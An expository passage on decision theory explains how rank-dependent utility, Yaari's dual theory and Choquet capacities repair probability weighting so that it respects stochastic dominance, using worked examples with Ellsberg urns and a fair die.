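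When each probability is weighted separately, every increasing curve other than w(p) = p violates dominance. Take two probabilities p and q that sum to at most 1. If w(p) + w(q) is greater than w(p + q), the score rises when we split a prize with probability p + q into the same prize with probability p and a very slightly smaller one with probability q. If w(p) + w(q) is less, the score falls when we make the same split but with a very slightly larger second prize. Dominance therefore requires w(p) + w(q) = w(p + q) in every case, and the only increasing curve that satisfies this is w(p) = p.

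The 1979 theory partly guards against violations of dominance with an editing phase, in which people discard a gamble if they see that another dominates it. This can produce cycles of preference. The dominated gamble above scores 26.2, so it beats a sure $22, and the sure $22 beats the 10% chance of $100, which scores 18.6. But editing makes the 10% chance of $100 beat the dominated gamble. Tversky and Kahneman also mention rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1. On its own, this doesn't remove the violation, because the dominated gamble still scores higher, at about 26.9 against 20.7.

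John Quiggin's memoir of the period, *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty* (2022), describes a similar model that Jagdish Handa proposed in 1977. Handa's axioms included first-order dominance, which his model violated. The *Journal of Political Economy* received many comments pointing out the error but published only Peter Fishburn's. Quiggin, then a civil servant in Canberra writing an honours thesis, had sent one of the others. He calls Handa's error fruitful, and his attempt to correct it led him to the theory that economists now call *rank-dependent utility*.

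### Distorting the survival function

Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, let an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. He imagined someone whose wage is equally likely to be any amount from $20,000.01 to $21,000.00, and who also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. Any particular wage, such as $20,439.72, is about as unlikely as the prize, but it seems reasonable to weight the prize differently from a wage in the middle of the range.

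The theory applies w to the whole survival function, so the chance S(x) of receiving more than x becomes w(S(x)). Quiggin's own formula applies a function f to the probability of receiving x or less, which is equivalent when w(p) = 1 − f(1 − p).

The weights follow directly. Let the outcomes be x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The distorted chance of receiving at least xᵢ is w(pᵢ + … + pₙ), and the distorted chance of receiving more than xᵢ is w(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ). The weight of xᵢ is the difference:

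πᵢ = w(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − w(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ).

In the sum of the weights, every term cancels except w(1) − w(0), which equals 1, so the weights form a probability distribution. Rank-dependent utility is the expected utility under that distribution. For a fair die that pays its face value in dollars, the 0.61 curve gives these weights.

| Payoff | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
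| Probability | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Weight | 0.363 | 0.125 | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.097 | 0.239 |

Distortion preserves first-order dominance. Suppose S_F(x) ≥ S_G(x) for every amount x. Since w is increasing, w(S_F(x)) ≥ w(S_G(x)) for every x, so the distorted F dominates the distorted G.

In the earlier example, the $100 in the worse gamble has weight w(0.05), or 0.132, and the $99 has weight w(0.10) − w(0.05), or 0.055. The worse gamble now scores about 18.58, just below the better gamble's 18.63. The difference is the lost dollar multiplied by its weight of 0.055.

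Wakker, in *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, uses pictures to argue for the repair. Baucells Alibés and Heukamp (2007), in *Stochastic Dominance and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, describe how a utility function stretches the horizontal axis of a distribution's graph, where the amounts are, and a distortion stretches the vertical axis. If one curve lies above another, it still does after either kind of stretching. Weighting each probability separately changes the thickness of each outcome's layer, and the thicknesses no longer add up to 1.

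Quiggin's first axioms restricted the independence axiom to 50–50 mixtures, which implied that w(1/2) = 1/2. *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (Quiggin and Wakker, 1994) corrected an error in the derivation, and later versions of the theory dropped the requirement that w(1/2) = 1/2. The evidence is also against this requirement, since the estimated w(0.5) was below 0.5 for all 25 of Tversky and Kahneman's students.

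Rank dependence also allows Allais's pattern, in which people take the sure $1 million in the first choice but the chance of $5 million in the second. Let r be the utility of $5 million divided by that of $1 million, with the utility of nothing at 0. Under expected utility, the first preference requires r below 1.1 and the second requires r above 1.1. Under the 0.61 curve, both preferences hold for any r between about 1.05 and 1.47. The power of 0.88 gives an r of about 4.1, so Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates do not reproduce the pattern at these stakes. Those estimates come from gambles over at most $400, and utility would have to flatten out much more at millions of dollars to produce the pattern.

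Tversky and Kahneman's *cumulative prospect theory* (1992) applies this method to gains and losses separately, with a second curve for losses. For an even chance of winning or losing, their median estimates give the gain a weight of 0.42 and the loss a weight of 0.45. These sum to 0.87, so they do not form a distribution. A single distortion for both would require the weights to sum to 1, so if one were below a half, the other would have to be above it. No student's estimates met this requirement. For gambles that can bring either a gain or a loss, the leading descriptive theory therefore does not simply replace one distribution with another, although it still respects dominance. Tversky and Kahneman concede that, because it does, the theory can no longer explain why people violate dominance when it is hard to see.

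### Yaari's dual theory

Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, kept the distortion but dropped the utility function. A gamble without losses is then worth the area under its distorted survival function. The rule in the previous section that cubed the survival function is an example, with w(p) = p³.

Yaari derived the theory by redefining the mixtures in the independence axiom. In expected-utility theory, we mix two lotteries by tossing a coin to decide which one to play. Yaari instead mixes the payments, formally by averaging the two lotteries' quantiles (Experimental Economics Center, 2006). For example, mixing an even chance of $0 or $10 half and half with an even chance of $2 or $8 averages the two worst outcomes and the two best, giving an even chance of $1 or $9. A coin toss between the lotteries would give each of the four original amounts a chance of 1/4. The *dual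 independence* axiom requires that if a person prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in Yaari's way does not reverse the preference.

Pairing worst with worst matters because neither lottery can then hedge the other. Acts paired this way are *comonotonic*, meaning they never move in opposite directions from one state to another. *Dual Theory of Choice with Multivariate Risks* (Galichon and Henry, 2021) extends the theory to outcomes with several dimensions. It shows that anyone who respects first-order dominance and satisfies independence for comonotonic prospects behaves as if adding up quantiles with fixed weights.

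In expected-utility theory, a person who dislikes risk must value an extra dollar less when rich than when poor, because concave utility represents both attitudes. In Yaari's theory, someone can value every dollar equally and still pay only $42 for an even chance of $100. But the theory also implies that an investor dividing a fixed sum between cash and a stock will put everything into one or the other, unless a dollar in each has exactly the same value to the investor. This is because doubling every payoff doubles a gamble's value and adding a sure dollar adds a dollar, so the portfolio's value is linear in the share of stock. Rank-dependent utility avoids this implication by combining a curved utility function with a curved weighting of probabilities.

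### Which transformations are distortions

Some rules respect dominance but are not distortions, such as replacing every distribution with its mean, received with certainty, or adding the same independent noise to every payoff. In *Distributional transforms, probability distortions, and their applications*, Liu, Schied and Wang (2020) call any rule that turns one distribution into another a *distributional transform*. They prove that the distortions are the transforms that respect first-order dominance, are lower semicontinuous (a one-sided continuity condition), and *commute* with changes of outcome scale.

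Two operations commute when their order makes no difference. Van Oosten and Wang's rescaling condition requires this of mappings that start from acts. The rule that substitutes the mean does not meet this condition. For an even chance of $0 or $100, the mean is $50, whose square root is about 7.07, but the mean of the square roots is 5.

Under this condition, a transform can change the probabilities in a gamble such as an even chance of $0 or $100, but it cannot add an outcome. Suppose it turned that gamble into a distribution with some chance of $30. A change of scale can leave $0 and $100 where they are but move $30 to $40. The original gamble stays the same, so its transform must stay the same, but commuting requires the $30 to become $40. The full proof by Liu and colleagues uses a 2009 theorem by Christopher Chambers to show that every quantile of the new distribution is a quantile of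 the old one at some other fixed level. The transform therefore only reassigns ranks, as a distortion does.

Chambers, Liu and Wang (2023), in *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions*, later found that commuting alone is enough if the changes of scale may also have flat stretches and w may have jumps of any kind. Their example is an economist who observes incomes before tax and does not know the tax code. If the economist's model distorts the distribution of income, applying the distortion before the tax gives the same result as applying it after.

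Chambers and colleagues also prove the converse, that any transform that commutes with every distortion must be a change of outcome scale. Taking the expected value after a change of scale gives expected utility, and taking it after a distortion gives Yaari's theory, so this result shows precisely how Yaari's theory is the dual of expected utility. Rank-dependent utility combines both operations and in general commutes with neither class, because changes of scale do not commute with each other. For example, doubling an amount and then adding 1 gives a different result from adding 1 and then doubling.

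### Second-order dominance needs more

An increasing distortion can reverse second-order dominance. A sure $10 second-order dominates a 10% chance of $100, since both have a mean of $10. Under the 0.61 curve, however, the gamble is worth $18.63 to someone with linear utility, and someone with a utility power of 0.88 would still prefer it to the sure $10. This fits the students' valuations. They valued a gamble above its mean 78% of the time when the chance of a gain was 10% or less, but only 10% of the time when it was 50% or more.

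Rank-dependent utility respects second-order dominance when the utility function is concave and w is convex, meaning that w gets steeper as the probability rises. The simplest mean-preserving spread moves a dollar from one outcome to a better, equally probable one. Each outcome's weight is the rise in w over an interval as long as the outcome's probability, so the two intervals have equal length. The better outcome's interval lies further left, where a convex w is no steeper. The worse outcome therefore has at least as much weight, and the spread cannot raise the distorted mean. Concave utility reinforces this result because a dollar adds at least as much utility to the worse outcome as to the better one. Baucells Alibés and Heukamp combine the same two curvatures in their conditions for gains.

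If w is not convex, a person may never prefer a gamble to its mean and still welcome more risk. Suppose that utility is linear and that w takes the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.55 at probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, with straight lines in between. Because w(p) never exceeds p, the person never values a gamble above its mean. With four equally likely outcomes, the weights from worst to best are 0.45, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1. Payoffs of $0, $4, $4 and $8 are then worth $2.60, and the riskier $0, $3, $5 and $8 are worth $2.95. This could not happen under expected utility, where all the usual definitions of risk aversion amount to concave utility. Cohen shows in *Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models* that these definitions are not equivalent under rank dependence.

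### A belief or a taste for risk

Someone who values money linearly and will pay at most $42 for an even chance of $100 may believe they are more likely to lose than win. Or they may accept that the chance is a half but dislike the risk. Both explanations give winning a weight of 0.42 and predict the same choice. With enough choices between lotteries, we can separate the distortion from the utility function, but we cannot tell which explanation is right.

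Gumen, Ok and Savochkin (2014), in *Decision-Making under Subjective Risk*, defend a version of the belief reading. They model a coin toss as an act that pays one amount on heads and another on tails, together with the information that each side has a chance of a half. A person may understand this information and still assess their own luck differently, and people do say things like "I'm really not lucky when it comes to slot machines". Under a standard monotonicity assumption, a person who is neutral towards ambiguity does not distort probabilities, while aversion to uncertainty produces distortions that make people avoid risk. On this account, Allais's pattern is a special case of certain versions of Ellsberg's.

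An obvious objection is that these beliefs cannot be about the coin. The person would pay $42 for a bet on heads and $42 for a bet on tails, and chances of 0.42 and 0.42 do not add up to 1. The person must believe that whichever side they bet on becomes less likely, which is how people talk about bad luck but is not what Savage meant by probability. Gumen and colleagues also acknowledge that choices between lotteries reveal only part of the preferences in their model. To learn the rest, we would have to ask people to rank bets that assign different prizes to the events of a given lottery, or assume that their preferences belong to a suitable class.

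The distortion can also go in either step of the two-step procedure. We can put it in the first step, so that the bet becomes a distribution with a 0.42 chance of winning, and then apply expected utility. Or we can leave the chance at 0.5 and apply rank-dependent utility in the second step. The final ranking is the same. Van Oosten and Wang choose the step by convention. When a person sees no ambiguity, the distribution keeps its ordinary probabilities, and any distortion belongs to the statistic and counts as attitude to risk. Laeven and Stadje (2023) also separate attitude to risk from attitude to ambiguity, with one function that distorts known odds and another that expresses attitude to ambiguity.

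Ellsberg's urn shows why the second attitude needs its own treatment. The earlier winning chances were 1/3 for red, 0.25 for blue and 0.28 for yellow. Blue and yellow together have probability 2/3, so whatever the person believes about the mix, at least one of them has a probability of 1/3 or more. An increasing w would give that colour at least as much weight as red, but both 0.25 and 0.28 are below 1/3. So no such distortion of a probability that respects the known share of red balls can produce these figures, and they require a measure of events that is not a function of probability. Wakker (1990), in *Under Stochastic Dominance Choquet-Expected Utility and Anticipated Utility Are Identical*, proves that when probabilities are known and first-order dominance holds, the theory built on such measures reduces to rank-dependent utility.

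## The distribution under a non-additive measure

The urn figures require a *capacity*, a measure ν that gives every event a value between 0 and 1. The impossible event gets 0, the event that contains every state gets 1, and no event gets less than an event it contains. A probability measure is a capacity that is also additive over disjoint events. Gustave Choquet introduced capacities in 1954, and David Schmeidler applied them to decision theory in the 1980s.

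The following capacity fits the figures for the urn.

| Event | Value |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0.25 |
| Yellow | 0.28 |
| Red or blue | 0.583 |
| Red or yellow | 0.613 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Red and "blue or yellow" keep their known chances of 1/3 and 2/3. For "red or blue" and "red or yellow", we add the value of red to the value of the other colour, which suits a person who sees nothing ambiguous about red. If every winning bet pays $100, this person prefers red to blue, since 1/3 exceeds 0.25, and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", since 2/3 exceeds 0.613. These are the typical choices in Ellsberg's problem, and no probability measure is consistent with both.

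Sarin and Wakker (1992), in *A General Theory for Quantifying Beliefs*, describe an urn for which a preference between bets can reverse three times. It holds 100 balls, 20 of them red. Yellow and white together make up 40, green and white together make up 40, and the rest are blue. Someone who dislikes ambiguity may prefer betting on red to betting on yellow, then "yellow or white" to "red or white", then "red, white or green" to "yellow, white or green", and finally "anything but red" to "anything but yellow". The preferred event always has a known number of balls (20, 40, 60 and 80). Each step adds the same colour to both sides, so a capacity can represent these reversals but a probability measure cannot.

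### From a capacity to a distribution

The *Choquet mapping* sets the probability of receiving more than x equal to the capacity of the event that the act pays more than x:

S(x) = ν(X > x).

For bet B this gives $6 with probability 0.25, as before. The mapping becomes more interesting when an act has three different payoffs.

| Act | Red | Blue | Yellow | Probability of $6 | Probability of $3 | Probability of $0 | Mean |
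|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | $0 | $6 | $3 | 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.333 | $2.75 |
| J | $0 | $3 | $6 | 0.28 | 0.387 | 0.333 | $2.84 |

H pays more than $3 only on blue, which has capacity 0.25, and more than $0 on "blue or yellow", which has capacity 0.667. The probability of exactly $3 is the difference, 0.417. J swaps the two prizes, so it pays more than $3 only on yellow, which has capacity 0.28, and its probability of exactly $3 is 0.387.

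Blue has a weight of 0.25 in H and 0.387 in J. In H blue is the best colour, so its weight is the capacity of blue alone. In J yellow ranks above it, so blue's weight is what blue adds to yellow, 0.667 − 0.28. Under a probability measure the two weights would be equal. Here blue's weight is larger in J because adding blue to yellow produces an event with a known chance, which the person values.

With this particular capacity, the weights do not depend on where red ranks. Red always has a weight of 1/3, and blue has a weight of 0.25 when it pays more than yellow and 0.387 when it pays less. The person therefore acts as if using one of two probability measures, whichever puts more weight on the ambiguous colour that pays less.

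Those two measures are the ends of the capacity's *core*, the set of probability measures that give every event at least its capacity. Every measure in the core gives red exactly 1/3, because the capacity is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "blue or yellow". It can give blue any probability from 0.25 to 0.387, which corresponds to between 23 and 34 blue balls. The core can also be empty. Someone who likes ambiguity might assign capacities of 0.4 to blue, 0.4 to yellow and 1/3 to red, and no probability measure can give all three colors at least those values.

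The urn's capacity is also *supermodular*, meaning that the sum of the values of any two events is at most the sum of the values of their union and intersection. Equivalently, an event adds at least as much to a larger event as to a smaller one. Blue adds 0.25 to either the impossible event or red, and 0.387 to either yellow or "red or yellow". Every supermodular capacity that is continuous, in the sense explained below, has a non-empty core. Supermodularity is also relevant to whether a person values diversification.

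### The Choquet integral and Schmeidler's model

H's survival function has a height of 2/3 from $0 to $3 and 0.25 from $3 to $6, so the area under it, which is the mean, is 2 + 0.75, or 2.75. Computed directly from the capacity, this area is the *Choquet integral* of the act. With losses the formula has a second term:

∫X dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(X > x) dx − ∫₋∞^0 [1 − ν(X > x)] dx.

The second term matters for anyone who takes the other side of a bet. Bet B has a mean of $1.50. An act that loses $6 on blue and pays nothing otherwise has a mean of −$2.32, because blue now ranks below yellow and has a weight of 0.387. With linear utility, a person with nothing else at stake would pay at most $1.50 to hold the bet, would want at least $2.32 to issue it, and would do neither at prices in between.

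The Choquet integral of a sum of two acts equals the sum of their integrals when the acts are comonotonic, meaning that neither ever falls while the other rises. For example, H is the sum of a $3 bet on "blue or yellow" and a $3 bet on blue, which are comonotonic, and their means of $2 and $0.75 add up to H's mean of $2.75. A $6 bet on blue and a $6 bet on yellow are not comonotonic. Their means are $1.50 and $1.68, but together they pay $6 with a known chance of 2/3, a mean of $4, because each bet hedges the ambiguity of the other. Schmeidler proved in 1986 that a rule for valuing acts is a Choquet integral exactly when it respects statewise dominance, values a sure $1 at 1 and is additive for comonotonic acts.

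Schmeidler's *Choquet expected utility* (1989) evaluates an act by the Choquet integral of its payoffs' utilities. Van Oosten and Wang point out that this is the same as applying the Choquet mapping and then taking expected utility, because the rescaling condition lets us convert money into utility before or after the mapping, and the mean of the resulting distribution over utilities is the Choquet integral. With square-root utility, the integral for H is 0.25 × 2.449 + 0.417 × 1.732, or about 1.334, so its certainty equivalent is $1.78, compared with $1.84 for J.

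Schmeidler's model keeps part of Savage's sure-thing principle. If two acts agree on an event, changing their common payoff there cannot reverse the preference between them as long as all the acts, before and after the change, are comonotonic, since the ranks and therefore the weights stay the same. In Ellsberg's example, raising the payoff on yellow from $0 to $100 moves yellow above blue in the ranking, so the restricted principle does not apply.

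Wakker (1996), in *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle*, showed that rank-dependent theories differ from expected utility only in restricting the sure-thing principle to comonotonic acts. In every version axiomatised by then, restoring the full principle brings back expected utility. The result depends on technical assumptions that ensure a rich supply of outcomes or events. Wakker also adapted a 1959 example by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg to construct a capacity on five states that satisfies the full principle for bets with two outcomes, although no probability measure agrees with it.

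Wakker also reports an experiment that he and colleagues ran to test the restriction. The results suggested that general rank dependence describes choices no better than expected utility does, and that researchers need more specific forms of it. Because the experiment used known probabilities, it is stronger evidence against the general idea of rank-dependent weights than against using capacities to model ambiguity.

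### Why the three conditions lead to a capacity

Van Oosten and Wang prove that a mapping satisfies monotonicity, continuity and rescaling exactly when it is the Choquet mapping of a *continuous* capacity. A capacity is continuous if, when events grow towards their union or shrink towards their intersection, their values converge to the value of that union or intersection. With finitely many states, every capacity is continuous. The mapping that replaces each act with its lowest payoff comes from a capacity that assigns 0 to every event except the event containing all states. This capacity is not continuous when the state is a number between 0 and 1.

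Choquet mappings meet the conditions. If X pays at least as much as Y in every state, then X exceeds any amount x wherever Y does, so the event that X exceeds x has at least as high a capacity as the event that Y does. For rescaling, the utility of a payoff exceeds u(x) in exactly the states where the payoff exceeds x. For continuity, we bound a converging sequence of acts between two other sequences. At each step, the upper act pays in each state the highest amount that the original sequence pays there from that step on, and the lower act pays the lowest. The events where the upper acts exceed x shrink along the sequence, and the events where the lower acts exceed x grow, so the continuity of the capacity applies to both.

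The converse takes five steps.

1. The rescaling condition covers only strictly increasing functions. Van Oosten and Wang first extend it to functions with flat stretches by adding a small increasing term and letting it shrink to zero. The continuity condition guarantees that the distributions converge.

2. The mapping cannot introduce outcomes that the act never comes close to paying. Suppose it gave bet B some chance of an amount above $2 and up to $3. Take a function that sends all these amounts to $2, climbs back from $2 to $4 between $3 and $4, and leaves everything else alone. B never pays anything between $2 and $4, so the function does not change B, and the distribution should not change either. But the function moves the supposed probability down to $2, which is a contradiction.

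3. Consider an act that pays $1 on an event A and $0 otherwise. By the previous step, its distribution can contain only $0 and $1. We define ν(A) as the probability of $1. Monotonicity ensures that ν never falls when A grows, and the continuity condition makes ν continuous.

4. If two acts X and Y are comonotonic, each is a function of their sum that never decreases. For H, the $3 bet on "blue or yellow" is the first $3 of whatever H pays, and the $3 bet on blue is anything above that. These functions have flat stretches, which is why the first step was necessary. By rescaling, if q is a quantile of the sum, the quantile of X at the same level is the first function of q, and the quantile of Y is the second. The two functions add up to q, so the quantiles of comonotonic acts add up.

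5. Any act with finitely many payoffs, none negative, is a sum of comonotonic bets on nested events, as H is. The third step gives the distribution of each bet, and the fourth combines them into the distribution that the Choquet mapping assigns. Acts with infinitely many payoffs are limits of such acts. To cover losses, we add a constant that makes every payoff non-negative and subtract it again afterwards.

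For H, the last step adds two $3 bets. The bet on "blue or yellow" pays nothing at levels below 0.333 and $3 above, and the bet on blue pays nothing below 0.75 and $3 above. Their sum is $0 up to 0.333, $3 from there to 0.75 and $6 beyond, which is the distribution in the table.

The theorem restricts the form of the mapping but places few limits on the capacity's values. A capacity that assigns 0.9 to red meets all three conditions even though only a third of the balls are red. We therefore need a separate requirement that the capacity equal the known probability wherever there is one. Van Oosten and Wang call such a capacity *risk conforming*.

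### Cumulative dominance

The theorem starts from a mapping, which nobody can observe directly. Sarin and Wakker (1992), in *A Simple Axiomatization of Nonadditive Expected Utility*, start from preferences instead. Their main axiom, *cumulative dominance*, translates first-order dominance into a condition on bets. If, for every amount, a person is at least as willing to bet on X paying that amount or more as on Y doing so, then the person must like X at least as much as Y.

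This lets us check dominance without probabilities. To compare J with H, we first compare the bets on getting $6. J pays $6 on yellow and H pays $6 on blue, and the person prefers to bet on yellow. Both acts pay $3 or more on "blue or yellow", so the bets on getting at least $3 are the same. Cumulative dominance therefore requires the person to like J at least as much as H.

In their first paper, Sarin and Wakker derived Choquet expected utility by combining this axiom with Savage's sure-thing principle for acts that depend only on unambiguous events. In *A General Result for Quantifying Beliefs* (1994), they required the principle only for unambiguous bets with two outcomes. This weaker requirement still gives the unambiguous events additive probabilities, but it no longer implies expected utility. In the resulting model, a capacity assigns each act a distribution over outcomes, and the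 distributions can be evaluated by any rule that respects strict first-order dominance and is continuous under mixing.

The longer 1992 version illustrates the gain with an urn of 100 balls, of which 20 are red, 25 black, 15 white, and 40 yellow or orange in unknown proportion. Sarin and Wakker give the choices that most subjects made in four pairs.

| Preferred by a majority | Alternative |
|---|---|
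| $3,000 for certain | $4,000 unless the ball is red |
| $4,000 on red | $3,000 on black |
| $4,000 on red | $4,000 on yellow |
| $4,000 on yellow or orange | $4,000 on red or orange |

The first two choices are a version of Allais's pattern. Under expected utility, with the utility of receiving nothing set to 0, the first requires the utility of $3,000 to be more than 0.8 times that of $4,000, and the second requires it to be less. The last two choices are Ellsberg's pattern. Of these two patterns, Choquet expected utility allows only Ellsberg's, and probabilistic sophistication allows only Allais's.

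A Choquet mapping followed by rank-dependent utility allows all four choices. Suppose yellow has a capacity of 0.15 and "red or orange" has 0.35, and the person applies Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve with parameter 0.61, taking money at face value. The person prefers the sure $3,000 to the gamble, which is worth about $2,430, and prefers the bet on red, worth about $1,043, to the bet on black, worth about $872. The last two choices follow under any increasing weighting curve, because red's known probability of 0.2 exceeds yellow's capacity of 0.15, and the known probability of 0.4 for "yellow or orange" exceeds the capacity of 0.35 for "red or orange".

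Klaus Nehring proposed a variant of cumulative dominance that compares the events of getting an amount *or less*. Under this variant, one act is at least as good as another if, for every amount, the person is no more willing to bet that the first act will yield that amount or less than that the second will. Sarin and Wakker show that the variant is not equivalent to the original condition, because it forces the capacities of an event and its complement to sum to 1, which rules out Ellsberg's choices.

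The urn shows why, if we compare a bet on blue with a roulette bet that has a known 0.387 chance of winning. The bet on blue wins nothing if the ball is red or yellow, an event with capacity 0.613, and the roulette bet wins nothing on an event with probability 0.613. The person is equally willing to bet on either losing event, so the variant requires the bet on blue and the roulette bet to be equally good. But the person values the bet on blue only as highly as a bet with a known 0.25 chance of winning. The true counterpart of cumulative dominance compares losing events by the person's willingness to bet against them.

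### Axioms for a capacity followed by any statistic

Van Oosten and Wang adapt this approach to acts with infinitely many payoffs. They take the probabilities of unambiguous events as given, whereas Sarin and Wakker derive them from preferences, as Savage did. We can think of unambiguous events as the results of a fair roulette wheel, and call an act that depends only on the wheel a wheel act. The axioms are as follows.

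| Axiom | What it requires | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | An act that pays at least as much in every state is at least as good | Places every act between two sure amounts, and every event between impossibility and certainty |
| Risk conformity | Wheel acts with the same distribution are equally good | Turns preferences over wheel acts into preferences over distributions |
| Strict risk monotonicity | A wheel act that almost surely pays at least as much, and pays more with positive probability, is strictly better | Leaves only one sure amount that is as good as a given act, and only one wheel probability that is as good as a given event |
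| Continuity | Weak preferences survive limits of acts with payoffs inside common bounds | Ensures that these amounts and probabilities exist, and makes the capacity and the statistic continuous |
| Cumulative dominance | If the person is indifferent, for every amount, between betting on X exceeding it and on Y exceeding it, X and Y are equally good | Extends the capacity from bets to all acts |

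Under the first four axioms, every event has a unique *matching probability*, the known probability of winning that makes a person indifferent between a bet with that probability and a bet on the event. Researchers can measure this number in experiments. The matching probabilities form a continuous capacity that equals the known probability for any event that has one.

The fifth axiom connects this capacity to acts with more than two payoffs. We can evaluate H by building a wheel act that pays $6 on a quarter of the wheel, $3 on the next 41.7% and nothing on the rest. For every amount, the person is indifferent between betting that H pays more and betting that the wheel act pays more. By cumulative dominance, H and the wheel act are equally good. The wheel act has the distribution that the Choquet mapping gives H, so the person evaluates H by applying to that distribution whatever statistic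 they use for known risks. Van Oosten and Wang prove that the five axioms hold exactly when a person evaluates all acts in this way. The capacity is unique, and the statistic is unique up to a continuous, strictly increasing change of scale.

For this to work, the wheel must have events with enough different probabilities. The urn alone has known probabilities of only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it has no match for a value of 0.25 for blue. Van Oosten and Wang assume that every event on the wheel contains smaller events of every lower probability. Every event then has a match on the wheel, and every distribution with bounded payoffs is the distribution of some wheel act. If no available act had a given distribution, preferences might not determine the statistic's value for it.

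Because the result leaves the choice of statistic open, it covers models that Choquet expected utility does not. For example, a person may compute an act's certainty equivalent under each of several exponential utility functions and then average these certainty equivalents. Van Oosten and Wang characterise this model with one additional axiom, under which adding the same independent gamble to two wheel acts does not change their ranking.

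Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, axiomatise a model from Amos Tversky and Craig Fox (1995) that also distorts probabilities. A curve g transforms the capacity ν of each event into a weight, and the value of an act is the Choquet integral of its utilities with respect to g(ν). With the 0.61 curve, red gets a weight of 0.34 and "blue or yellow" a weight of 0.51. These sum to 0.85, although both chances are known. Non-additive weights therefore do not by themselves indicate ambiguity, and the capacity has to match known probabilities before we can separate distortion from ambiguity.

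When all events are unambiguous, Sarin and Wakker's axioms characterise probabilistic sophistication. Sarin and Wakker (2000), in *Cumulative dominance and probabilistic sophistication*, use cumulative dominance to simplify and generalise Machina and Schmeidler's result.

### What the values mean

A capacity measures willingness to bet, which may differ from belief. Sarin and Wakker give the example of a race between a brown rabbit and a white one. Someone may agree that each has a 50% chance of winning, yet value a bet on either rabbit no more than a bet with a known 40% chance of winning. They may lack confidence in their judgment, or expect to blame themselves for picking the slower rabbit but not for losing a coin toss, which is just bad luck.

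The values also depend on which events we use for matching. Sarin and Wakker imagine two roulette wheels, one fair and one asymmetric. A person maximises expected value on the fair wheel but distorts the probabilities on the asymmetric one with a quadratic curve. If the curve squares them, an event with a probability of 1/2 on the asymmetric wheel is worth as much as a 1/4 chance on the fair one. The event has a capacity of 1/4 if we use the fair wheel as the standard for matching, and 1/2 if we use the asymmetric wheel. Both wheels satisfy the axioms for unambiguous events, so the axioms alone do not determine which to use. Either the person has to judge which probabilities are settled, or we must treat the capacity as relative to a chosen standard.

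A common objection is that someone with a non-additive capacity is certain to lose money. Suppose that a person with linear utility and the urn's capacity owns a $10 bet on blue and a $10 bet on yellow, and owes $10 if the ball is blue or yellow. The three positions cancel out. If the person values each one separately, they would sell the first bet for $2.50 and the second for $2.80, then pay $6.67 to get rid of the debt, losing $1.37 overall.

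Sarin and Wakker reply that such a person would not value each position separately. Selling the bet on blue leaves them facing a $10 loss on blue, which has a weight of 0.387, so they would ask for $3.87. They would then sell the bet on yellow for $2.80, pay $6.67 to escape the debt, and come out even. The reply works only for a person who keeps track of everything they hold. Anyone who considers bets one at a time, as subjects in experiments presumably often do, can still lose money this way.

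### Capacities that respect a given probability

If a person has a probability measure P over all events and respects first-order dominance under P, their capacity ν must be a non-decreasing function of P. When two events have the same probability, bets on them with the same prize have the same distribution. Each bet then weakly dominates the other, so the person must be indifferent between them, and the two events have the same capacity. When one event is more probable, the bet on it dominates the bet on the other, so it cannot have a lower capacity. This is the step behind the reduction to rank-dependent utility that Wakker proved in 1990.

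If the capacity also matches the known probabilities of a rich wheel, and P agrees with them, the capacity must equal P. Every event has the same P-probability as some wheel event, so it has the same capacity as that wheel event, and the wheel event's capacity is its probability. Someone whose capacity matches the wheel but is not additive must therefore violate dominance under every probability measure that agrees with the wheel, as people with Ellsberg's preferences do.

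### Dominance relative to a capacity

We can still use first-order stochastic dominance when we replace probabilities with a capacity, by applying it to the distributions that the capacity produces. Aldalbahi and Grigorova (2025), in *The randomly distorted Choquet integrals with respect to a G-randomly distorted capacity*, say that Y dominates X relative to a capacity if Y has at least as high a Choquet expected utility for every utility function that never decreases with money. They show that the capacity of the event that Y exceeds any given amount is then at least as high as for X, and that Y's quantiles are at least as high as X's. The converse also holds for a continuous capacity, because Choquet expected utility is then ordinary expected utility under the distribution the capacity produces.

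J dominates H in this sense because its chance of paying more than $3 is 0.28, compared with 0.25 for H, and their survival functions are otherwise the same. Anyone who applies this capacity to the urn and maximises Choquet expected utility must therefore like J at least as much as H, whatever their attitude to risk. *Stochastic dominance with nonadditive probabilities* (1993) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for dominance between capacities rather than between acts.

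Rostek (2007), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives an earlier example of a model that uses a capacity to derive the distributions of acts, then ranks them by something other than expected utility. In Rostek's model, a person ranks acts by a single quantile τ of their distributions, such as the median. Using the lowest quantile amounts to maximising the worst payoff, and using the highest amounts to maximising the best. The median of both H and J is $3, so someone who maximises the median is indifferent between them. The two acts differ only at quantiles above 0.72 and up to 0.75, where H pays $3 and J pays $6.

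Under Rostek's central axiom, every act has a pivotal event. We can change the payoffs outside that event without affecting the act's value, as long as payoffs above the payoff on that event do not fall below it and those below do not rise above it. If we value H by its median, the pivotal event is yellow. Another axiom makes beliefs additive. When Rostek drops it, the remaining four axioms characterise quantiles with respect to a capacity.

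Quantiles are not statistics in Van Oosten and Wang's sense, because J strictly dominates H relative to the capacity but has the same median. Matching probabilities also cannot pin down the beliefs of someone who maximises the median. Such a person is equally willing to bet on events with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, so a bet on an event likelier than not matches a range of known chances. Rostek therefore has to infer beliefs from acts with more than two payoffs.

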